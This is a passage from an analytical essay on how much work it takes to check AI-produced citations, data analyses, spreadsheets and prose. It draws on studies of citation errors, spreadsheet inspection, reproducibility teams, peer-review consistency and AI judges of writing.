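In DeepTRACE, 20.9% of GPT-5's citations were wrong, which is close to the human error rate. The 6% for Claude with web search is well below it. These comparisons are loose because human raters judged the medical papers, and the human rate counts citing a source that only repeats someone else's finding as an error. Rates also varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The best agents may well cite about as accurately as medical authors, but only a study that judged both by the same criteria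 could show this.

### Kosmos: three kinds of claim in one system

Kosmos, an AI system made by Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists whether each of 102 statements from three of these reports was accurate.

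| Origin of the statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The experts didn't see the code or the cited papers. They did their own analysis or literature search, so the result shows how often the statements were right, not how often the citations supported them. A reader who follows the citations can work faster but may make the same mistake Kosmos made.

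The synthesis figure rests on 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, a gap this large between synthesis and the rest would seldom arise by chance. A gap is also to be expected, because a statement that combines several findings can be wrong even if each finding is right, like the word "without" in the sentence about the four-day week. The evaluators noted that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

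Edison Scientific ran this evaluation of its own product. The paper calls the evaluators independent, but several scientists who evaluated Kosmos's output also co-authored the paper, and the company chose the three reports as "representative". The low score for synthesis is more credible than the high scores, because a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product.

The paper doesn't report how long the experts took. To estimate how much human work Kosmos replaces, Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At those speeds, redoing one analysis for each of the 55 data statements would take 110 hours, and reading one paper for each of the 28 literature statements would take seven hours. They say that finding the valuable discoveries in a report takes a lot of time, and that no automated method can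 reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and significant.

### Which step did people skip?

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on the system that penalises welfare recipients. Deloitte had used a generative AI model for part of the work, and the report cited academic works that didn't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment. A lookup and a text search would have exposed these errors within minutes, so nobody can have completed even these quick checks. The government department said that the corrected version made the same recommendations. Perhaps the argument never depended much on the invented references, which would make them easier for reviewers to overlook.

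Invented references have also got past expert reviewers at academic conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It found 100 invented citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those it scanned (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, 2026). Between three and five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were from the most recent conference.

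Here the authors didn't check that their references existed, and neither did the reviewers. Reviewers have limited time and mostly spend it on harder questions, such as whether the method works. Ma notes that they can often form a first opinion of a paper's novelty and importance from the abstract and a figure, but checking whether its claims hold takes much longer. Neither task involves looking up the references. Reviewers may also assume that the authors have read what they cite.

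### What can software check?

Software is well suited to looking up references. GPTZero's tool searches the web and academic databases such as PubMed and Crossref. If each of the 4,841 papers had 50 references, a person spending a minute on each reference would need about 4,000 hours to look them all up.

People still have to examine what the software flags, because a database may be incomplete and authors make typing errors. GPTZero's staff checked each flagged citation. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed only 30 of its 464 suspicious references as invented, but it used a cautious standard, so some of the other 434 may be invented too. At five minutes each, checking all 464 would take nearly 39 hours, or more than an hour for each confirmed case.

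AI judges can compare a claim with its source, but the correlation of 0.62 in DeepTRACE suggests that a person should recheck anything important. Better links between claims and evidence would help both people and machines. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should tie each key claim to specific evidence and show contradictions. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper: a graph of which evidence supports or contradicts which claim. The author would do this work once, and every later checker would save time. But the blueprint would omit any contrary study the author hadn't found.

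Despite their names, "citation recall" and "citation thoroughness" don't measure how completely a report covers the literature. Citation recall, in Liu and colleagues' study, is the share of sentences that are fully supported. Citation thoroughness, in DeepTRACE, is the share of supporting links between the report's statements and the agent's listed sources that appear as citations in the report. An agent that missed half of the literature could get full marks on both.

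DeepTRACE comes closer by counting one-sided answers, those that don't include statements on both sides of a debated question. The share ranged from 55% of GPT-5's answers to 95% of Copilot's. But an answer can pass by including one token objection, even if it leaves out the most important study.

Research on citations by human authors has the same gap. None of the 46 studies in Baethge and Jergas's review looked at citations that an author should have included but didn't. Some benchmarks do grade an agent's reports for completeness, but the graders need an answer key.

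Users could test an agent by giving it the question behind an existing systematic review and counting how many of the review's studies it finds. If it found 36 of the 46 studies in a review of misquotation, they would know that it can miss about a fifth of the literature.

### Who can stop at the links?

A reader who wants an overview of a subject can check only the claims that matter most against their sources. On the assumptions in the table, even checking every claim for support takes about an eighth of the time needed to produce the report, which fits the view that checking work takes less time than doing it. The ratio may be lower still when the sources are at hand, since the audit took only 10–20 seconds per item.

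For someone who has to vouch for a literature review, the ratio of 0.80 is close to what Yuvaraj claims for lawyers. Few authors seem to check thoroughly enough to vouch for their work, since about one in six quotations in medical papers is wrong. An expert who knows the main studies can notice a missing one without repeating the whole search.

Machines have made it practical to look up every reference in thousands of papers, as the third view would predict. They might also help with completeness, because a second agent can run its own search while the checker reads the report. If the agent finds a large trial that contradicts the sentence about the four-day week, the checker can confirm that quickly. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the second agent may have used the same search engine and search terms as the first.

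## Data analysis and spreadsheets: can the choices be checked as well as the arithmetic?

Rerunning a data analysis confirms only that the same steps give the same answer, not that they were the right steps. An analysis still looks easier to check than a research report, because its source is often a single table and a computer can rerun every step in seconds.

### Four errors in twelve rows

Suppose a retail chain sends the staff of two shops on a sales course and compares them with the staff of two other shops. The chain will keep paying for the course if the training adds at least £26 a week to each person's sales. The table shows how much everyone's weekly sales rose.

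| Shop | Took the course? | Rise in weekly sales |
|---|---|---|
| North | Yes | Ana £60, Ben £50, Cara £55 |
| East | Yes | Dev £30, Eli £35, Fay £10 |
| South | No | Gus £20, Hana £25, Ivo £15 |
| West | No | Jo £10, Kim £5, Lee £15 |

The average rise is £40 with the course and £15 without it. The difference is £25, so the course just misses the target. An AI system could get a different answer in at least four ways, and none of them would produce an error message.

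The easiest mistake to find is a formula that stops a row short. The six people who took the course fill cells D2 to D7, but the system writes `=AVERAGE(D2:D6)`. This leaves out Fay and raises the difference to £31. Anyone who clicks on the cell can see the range and count the rows.

The second mistake happens when the system joins the sales table to the personnel file to find out who took the course. Ana changed contracts in the spring, so the personnel file lists her twice, and the joined table does too. Her £60 counts double, and the difference comes to £27.86. The instruction that joins the tables looks normal, and nobody would notice the duplicate by scrolling through a table of 50,000 rows. To find the mistake, a checker has to compare the number of rows with the number of people, which takes a minute for anyone who thinks of it.

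Third, the system runs a t-test, a standard way to estimate how likely a difference at least this large would be if the course had no effect. This probability, the p-value, is 0.012, which suggests that the course works. But the test assumes that the twelve results are independent, and they aren't, because people in the same shop share customers. A new bus stop outside North, for example, would raise the sales of all three people there. Comparing the four shops' averages instead gives a p-value of about 0.25, which is very weak evidence. To find this mistake, the checker has to know some statistics and ask how the firm chose who went on the course.

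Finally, Fay went home after the first morning. The system leaves her out because she didn't really take the course, and the difference is £31, the same figure the short range gave, but this time there is a defensible reason for it. The result without Fay better describes people who finish the course, although excluding her may also remove a less motivated person from only one side of the comparison. Including her measures what the firm gets for each place it pays for, which seems closer to what it wants to know. No calculation can settle this, and if the system doesn't mention the exclusion, the checker may never learn that there was a choice.

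### How many spreadsheet errors do people find?

The best evidence on the simpler mistakes comes from Raymond Panko, a spreadsheet researcher at the University of Hawaii. His 2016 paper, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that 967 people in 14 laboratory studies made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. It also collects detailed inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use, which found errors in 94%. Most of the inspectors were commercial auditors, and firms may have called them in for spreadsheets they were already worried about, so the share could be lower for spreadsheets in general.

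Still, a low error rate per cell is enough to spoil most large spreadsheets. If a result depends on 100 formulas and each has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.961¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals caught 63% of the errors and groups caught 83%, according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007). If people missed errors independently, three of them would catch 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. The groups caught fewer because some errors are hard for everyone to find, much as AI judges tend to err on the same items.

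The group meeting itself may add little. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) describes a separate experiment in which students worked alone. The researchers then combined the results of every possible set of three students and found that a set would have corrected 81% of the errors on average. Three colleagues could therefore inspect a spreadsheet separately and just merge their lists.

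*Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) gives one of the few timings of spreadsheet inspection. In Panko's experiment, students took about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with around 20 different formulas, or just over two minutes per formula. At that pace, one person would need 3¾ hours to inspect 100 formulas, and three people each inspecting all of them would need over 11 hours in total. If the group removed 83% of the errors, the chance that at least one of the 100 formulas was still wrong would be about 49%. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) warns that inspectors find fewer errors when they work faster.

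Some errors are much harder to find than others, which averages like these don't show. Panko cites a study in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. He adds that people are especially bad at noticing omissions. In another experiment he cites, experienced spreadsheet users finished sooner than inexperienced ones, which partly supports the assumption by Catalini and colleagues that experience makes checking easier, but they found no more errors.

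Software that scans spreadsheets for suspicious formulas has much the same limits as a spell checker. As Panko points out, it can't detect that somebody left out one of a company's ten main costs, or that a formula correctly calculates the wrong thing. Trying test inputs, as programmers do, only helps if someone knows what the result should be, and for most spreadsheets the only source of that answer is the spreadsheet itself.

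All of these experiments used spreadsheets with human errors. AI systems may make fewer typing mistakes and more mistakes about what the user meant, so detection rates could be quite different for AI-made spreadsheets.

### Tools that explain a generated formula

A user who can't read code has even less chance of finding an error in it. In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) use the title term for tools that help people double-check AI output, and describe two that Microsoft researchers built for spreadsheets.

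One approach translates the generated code back into plain steps. If someone asks for average monthly sales, the tool might show "Create column monthly_sales_avg" and "Column sales divided by 12". A user whose table has one row per month would see at once that dividing by 12 is wrong. They could then edit the steps instead of guessing how to reword the request.

The second tool, ColDeco, splits a complicated formula into helper columns, each described in plain language. It also groups rows that the formula treats the same way. In one example, a formula is supposed to combine the initials of people's first, middle and last names, but it wrongly returns a missing value for some rows. ColDeco separates those rows from the ones that got an abbreviation, so the user can look at a row or two from each group instead of reading the whole table.

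Tools like these would make the short range in the sales analysis easy to spot, because anyone can compare "average of D2 to D6" with the table. They might also show that the joined table has 13 rows. They wouldn't reveal that the staff of one shop share customers, because that fact isn't in the formula. Gordon and colleagues warn that people may rely on such tools too much, since understanding a result better doesn't guarantee it's correct. Their paper gives no figures for how many more errors people find with either tool.

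### Checking the procedure and checking the data

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 data analysts at a large software company check AI-written analyses (*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*). The researchers put real questions to OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool that writes and runs analysis code, and picked ten of its answers, eight of which were wrong. The participants could see the code, a written explanation, the original data and the tables from each intermediate step.

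One question was how many items bought in November were later returned. The AI system added up the returned units when it should have counted the different products. Another was which five Nivea products had the highest ratings, and the system missed the products listed under the brand "Nivea Men".

Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways of checking. People who check the procedure mostly read the explanation and code to find out what the AI system did. People who check the data mostly look through the tables to see whether the numbers make sense. The participants started with the procedure in 41 of 52 checks. In 17 of the 31 cases where they had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed it, they turned to the data next.

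Each way of checking finds errors that the other can miss. A step that selects products with the brand "Nivea" looks right to anyone reading the procedure, because the second brand name is visible only in the data. In the sales analysis, a checker can find the short range by reading the formula and Ana's second row by looking at the table. Relying on the explanation can also mislead people. One participant used it to work out the answer to the November question, got the same wrong number as the AI system and accepted it.

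The participants noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 checks, but the analysis was wrong in 39, so at least five errors seem to have gone unnoticed. People in ordinary work might notice less, because the participants had first done a practice task with a deliberate error to make them alert to mistakes. Participants spent about 40 minutes each on the tasks, or roughly 17 minutes per check, including time to understand the question and think aloud. Nobody timed the same people doing the analyses themselves, so the checking ratio is unknown. It could well be close to 1 for a question as short as the one about November, since filtering a table by month and status takes only a few minutes.

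Participants often found errors faster when the AI system had stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, for example, it stated its false assumption that the column "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. A user can ask for a list of assumptions with every analysis, and reading one takes far less time than reading the code. But the tasks all involved sorting, filtering and combining data, and none involved a statistical test, so the study doesn't show whether analysts would have caught the t-test.

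### Excel, summaries and email in one trial

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is unusual because it compares data analysis with other office work. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for programs like Word and Excel. In early 2025, evaluators watched staff do short tasks with or without it. A second evaluator then scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which had been produced with Copilot.

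| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |
| PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5 | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |

Copilot users summarised reports in less than a third of the time taken by people without it and scored higher for accuracy, but in Excel they took about a fifth longer and scored lower. Only three people with Copilot and three without did the Excel task, and the writing tasks had three with and two without. One unusually skilled person could produce most of these gaps, and Copilot has changed since the test. The table is weak evidence that AI helps more with summaries than with data, and the department says to treat it with caution.

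The difference between what people did and what they reported may remain after the scores are out of date. For a week, 300 staff kept diaries of how they used Copilot. They estimated that it saved them an average of 0.6 hours per data analysis, after the evaluators adjusted for unused output and for tasks people did only because they had Copilot. They also said that checking took less time than usual in 40% of the 48 data analyses, and more time in only 12.5%. If the Excel results are typical, people were checking less in the kind of work that most needed it. The diaries can't confirm this, because nobody looked for errors in the recorded analyses.

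### What statcheck can see

Some statistical results are very quick to check. Psychology researchers usually report a t-test in a fixed form, such as "t(10) = 3.06, p = .012". The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which here is the number of people minus two. The first two numbers determine the third, so a computer can recalculate the p-value without the data. A free program called statcheck does this for every such result it finds in a paper. If the p-value above were misprinted as .0012, statcheck would flag it.

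This makes statcheck good at finding numbers that a person or a language model has copied wrongly. It can't read results in an unusual format, and it doesn't check where the numbers came from. The result above passes, even though it comes from the faulty test from the sales course. With Ana counted twice, the result is t(11) = 3.43, p = .006. With Fay left out, by accident or on purpose, it is t(9) = 5.06, p < .001. Both of these pass too, because each p-value follows correctly from its calculation, even though that calculation may not have been the right one to do.

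### When competent analysts disagree

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, showed how much such choices can matter. They gave 29 research teams the same data on football players and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds.

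The teams used different statistical methods and took different other facts into account, such as a player's position. Mistakes don't seem to be the main reason for the spread, though some teams may have made them. The teams also rated the quality of each other's methods, but neither these ratings nor the analysts' expertise explained the differences in their results. A reviewer who saw only one of the 29 analyses might reasonably have approved it without knowing that another competent team would have reached a different conclusion.

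When an AI system does the analysis, the user also sees only one of many possible results. This may partly explain why, in the evaluation of Kosmos, experts agreed with far more of its data-analysis statements than its statements interpreting several findings together. Two experts analysing the same data can often agree on a number but disagree about what it means.

### Does AI help people find errors in published analyses?

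*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question. The 288 researchers worked in 103 teams to try to reproduce the results of quantitative social science papers, which means using the original data and methods to see whether the same numbers come out. The organisers randomly assigned each team to work without AI, to work with its help, or to let an AI system do the checking with as little guidance as possible.

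Brodeur and colleagues report that teams without AI reproduced results as often as teams that used it, and found significantly more major errors. AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams, which were also the worst at proposing and running robustness checks. These checks repeat an analysis with different reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds.

It isn't clear why AI would make people find fewer errors. The assisted teams may have spent time writing prompts while the others read code, or they may have relied on AI reviews that missed errors. The experiment used general-purpose models from early 2025 or before, and current models are much better at code, so the gap could be smaller now or even reversed.

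The version that Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues published the following year, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), gives the AI-led approach a success rate of 37%. They suggest that this could still be useful where human review isn't feasible. If a journal ran such a system on 1,000 papers whose results were all reproducible, it could confirm about 370 of them with very little human work. The other 630 would need a closer look, because a failed attempt doesn't show whether the paper or the AI system was at fault.

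### What is left to check once the sums are right?

For some errors, checking a data analysis takes far less work than doing it. Counting the rows after a join or recalculating a p-value takes seconds, but each check finds only the kind of error it was designed for. Checking that a spreadsheet contains no errors at all means going through it formula by formula, and even three people working together will miss some.

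Someone accountable for the result could have a colleague repeat the analysis without seeing the AI system's version. This brings the checking ratio to about 1, as Yuvaraj would expect. If the two answers match, a slip like the short range is unlikely, because the colleague would have to make the same one. But if they differ, both may be defensible, as the 29 teams' results show. Redoing the work therefore can't prove that a choice was right. Whoever signs the analysis has to know which choices it contains and be ready to defend them.

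Machines could help most by showing which choices matter. If an analysis involves five choices with two reasonable options each, there are 32 versions, and a computer can run them all in seconds. If all 32 lead to the same conclusion, nobody needs to debate the choices; otherwise, a person can concentrate on the ones that change the answer. For the sales course, a system that reported "£25 with Fay, £31 without her" would show the manager that the decision depends on whether she is included. Somebody still has to think of the options to try, and AI-led teams were weakest at that in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. If the list included Fay but not the shops, the manager would still be too confident that the course works.

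## Prose: can quality be judged more cheaply than it can be produced?

Reading speeds suggest that prose is easier to check than to write. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. A 1,000-word essay therefore takes about four minutes to read. Assuming it takes three hours to write, the ratio of checking time to writing time is about 0.02.

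But one reading doesn't fully check even the wording. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired professional writers to correct AI-written paragraphs averaging 205 words. A batch of 25 typically took three hours. At that pace, 1,000 words take 35 minutes, and the ratio rises to about 0.2. The three hours included rewriting faulty phrases but no fact-checking, since most of the paragraphs were fiction.

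### What one reading can settle

Suppose a councillor asks an AI system for an essay in favor of more cycle lanes, and it writes, "Since the town opened its first lanes, accidents involving cyclists have fallen by 20%, so the lanes have made cycling safer." The councillor can tell from one reading that the grammar is correct and the tone suits a public meeting, but has to find the accident records to check the figure.

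The conclusion can be wrong even if the figure is right. If bicycle trips fell 30% while accidents fell 20%, the risk per trip rose by about 14%, since 0.8/0.7 is 1.14. The sentence doesn't mention trips, so the councillor will notice the problem only by thinking about why accidents fell.

### E-mails, essays and novels

Someone who asks AI for an e-mail telling parents that a school trip has moved to Friday already knows the facts, so they can check almost everything by reading it, including whether it leaves out packed lunches. Reading 150 words takes under 40 seconds. AI may still save little time. In the UK government's small Copilot trial, it made almost no difference to the time people spent on e-mails.

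For the essay, the ratio depends on how much thinking the councillor did beforehand. Suppose the three hours are split evenly between finding figures, working out the argument and writing. A councillor who has done the first two and asks only for the wording can check the result quickly. One who supplied only the topic may need most of those first two hours to check it, a ratio of up to about 0.7.

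A novel contains little to look up, so checking it is mostly a matter of judgement. Reading 100,000 words takes about six and a half hours. Correcting them at the pace and pay of the professional writers would take about 59 hours and cost $1,950. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives figures that imply trained writers would charge about $27,000 for the same length, so correction costs about 7% as much as writing. But correcting paragraphs separately wouldn't reveal a plot that stops making sense partway through the book.

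### Two committees for the same paper

A check that relies on judgement is more conclusive when competent people agree. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference organisers tested for such agreement by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the test | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
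| Share of accepted papers that the other committee didn't accept | about 50% | 51% |

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees would have disagreed on 35% of papers if they had accepted them at random at the same rate. When the organisers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers why the committees had disagreed, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases, the committees valued the contribution differently, or one had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

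The reviewers were judging human-written research as well as its prose, so the analytical essay is the closest comparison. The review form included a question about how many hours each review took, but Beygelzimer and colleagues don't report the answers, so the experiment doesn't provide a checking ratio.

### Why more readers don't bring certainty

More reading can find a missed error, but it can't settle a difference in taste. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, tried to measure how much of the disagreement came from personal opinion. They had chaired the 2014 conference, and they modelled each reviewer's score as a sum:

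score = quality of the paper + strictness of the reviewer + personal opinion of this paper

They estimated the variances of the three parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once they had corrected for strictness, about half of the variation came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. If those opinions are independent, the average scores of two groups of n reviewers should have a correlation of

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/n)

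This gives 0.50 for single reviewers and 0.75 for groups of three. The real committees had at least three reviewers per paper, but their average scores correlated at only 0.55, so extra reviewers helped less than the model predicts. In 2021, the correlation rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a verdict was right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree and still be wrong. They also found that higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers, but not significantly so among accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, though, and the accepted papers had all scored fairly well, which makes a correlation harder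 to find.

### Expert and general readers

A 2025 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues offers evidence on whether people agree more about creative writing. Readers compared excerpts of up to 450 words in which trained writers and AI models imitated well-known authors. The expert readers were 28 writers from leading American writing programmes, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. Neither group knew which excerpts were AI-written. Some of the AI excerpts came from ordinary models given instructions and examples, and others came from versions of ChatGPT that were each fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works.

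| | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the prompted AI text for quality | about 27% | about 57% |
| Agreement about those pairs (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Preferred the fine-tuned AI text for quality | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement about those pairs (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The percentages for prompted text are rough conversions of the published odds ratios. A kappa of 0.41 means that two experts picked the same excerpt roughly three times out of four, similar to the 71% agreement in GDPval. Two general readers agreed barely more than half the time, so a writer who wants to know whether a story is good also has to decide whose opinion to rely on.

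Combining many expert ratings gives a more reliable result, but *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) calls the process labor-intensive. In a project described in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), 11 professional evaluators each trained for eight hours to apply the same scoring rules, a total of 88 hours before anyone scored a text.

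### What professional writers changed in AI text

Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) studied what experts object to in AI-written prose. Eight writers first edited 200 AI-written paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the 50 labels into seven kinds of fault. Then 18 writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and labelled each edit with one of the seven faults.

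The most common faults were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%). The rest were purple prose, a lack of detail and inconsistent tenses. All three models had much the same faults, despite instructions to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

Three of the writers also edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made an average of 9.4 changes per paragraph and the others about six. On average, 57% of the text one writer marked overlapped with text another had marked, but this fell to 23% when they also had to agree on the kind of fault. For example, all three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and rewrote it, and the third called it unnecessary and deleted it.

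The best models scored 46% on the same measure, not far below the experts. But the score is only the share of the text marked by a model that a writer also marked, so a model could score well and still miss most of the faults.

The researchers then had models rewrite the faulty passages. Expert readers generally ranked these rewrites above the original AI text but below the writers' own edits. The AI rewrites did no better when a writer, rather than the model, had picked the passages to change. For these models, recognising a bad phrase seems to have been easier than writing a better one, which fits the view that checking is easier than doing.

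### AI judges of writing

Three tests from 2025 measured how often AI judges prefer the same text as people do, which would be 50% of the time if the judges guessed. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) collected 4,729 comparisons, more than half of them by experts. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used preferences for stories on Reddit. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used pairs of similar length without grammatical or factual errors, so that only subjective quality differed.

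| Test | Best general AI model | Best judge trained to rate text |
|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 64.3% | 74.3% |
| Fein and colleagues | 73% | 78% |
| *Beyond Correctness* (English) | 68.7% | 81.8% |

The best scores were close to the rate at which two experts agree, but most judges did worse. In *Beyond Correctness*, 14 general models averaged 53.9%. GPT-4o scored 40.9% in the first test, worse than guessing, partly because it tended to rate AI writing above human writing.

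The judge that scored 74.3% may also have relied partly on recognising AI text rather than judging quality. In one set of pairs, each with a human and an AI text, it was right 99.8% of the time, but it was right only 67.3% of the time when both texts were by people. Pangram, a program that only detects AI text, scored 65.0% on the whole test. Recognising AI text won't help a judge much with the fine-tuned excerpts, because Pangram identified only 3% of them as AI-written and experts tended to prefer them.

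These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge better, but more recent work also gives reasons for caution. *SAGE* (2026) reports that AI judges of literature agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this doesn't show that experts would agree with them. In *What is Good?* (2026), Moëll had a model explain its scores for literary passages, then weakened features such as rhythm and vocabulary to see which ones affected the scores. The model's stated reasons didn't always match what affected its scores, so an AI judge's explanation is an unreliable way to check its verdict.

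### Is the reader's approval enough?

One could conclude from this disagreement that there is often little to verify in prose. If there is no right answer, a text is good enough once its readers like it. That seems reasonable for a thriller or a birthday poem. General readers slightly preferred even the prompted AI text to work by trained writers, and an expert's objections don't make them wrong to enjoy it.

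The other conclusion is that a writer vouches for the thought as well as the words. Readers of the councillor's essay will assume that the councillor believes its argument and can defend it if asked about the number of trips. Their approval doesn't show that the argument is sound, because a persuasive essay can make a bad argument convincing. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite research in which people who used AI to develop ideas felt less responsible for them. If that makes writers less likely to think an argument through, readers' approval is even weaker evidence that the argument is sound.

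Both conclusions can be right about different texts. The reader's approval is enough when a text is meant to please, but not when the reader will act on its claims.

### Prose and the three views

Wording takes much less work to check than to produce, as the first view predicts. But people disagree about what good style is, and agreement on what counts as a good solution is the first property on Wei's list, so verifier's law would predict slow progress. Even so, fine-tuning AI on an author's books, without a checker scoring each attempt, led experts to prefer its excerpts to those by trained writers. AI can evidently get better at hard-to-verify work if it has enough good examples to imitate.

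Yuvaraj's argument applies well to an essay that somebody signs without first working out its reasoning, because checking it requires much of the thinking the AI system was supposed to save. It applies much less to the e-mail about the school trip, or to fiction, where redoing the work would only add one more opinion.

AI judges are already useful for sorting drafts. In the 2025 test by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a trained judge picked the best of 20 edited versions of each draft, and professional writers ranked its choice above both the first draft and a randomly chosen edit. The writers agreed with the judge's preferences 66% of the time. Someone with twenty versions of a product description could let such a judge pick one and then read it. The councillor would still have to think about the bicycle trips.
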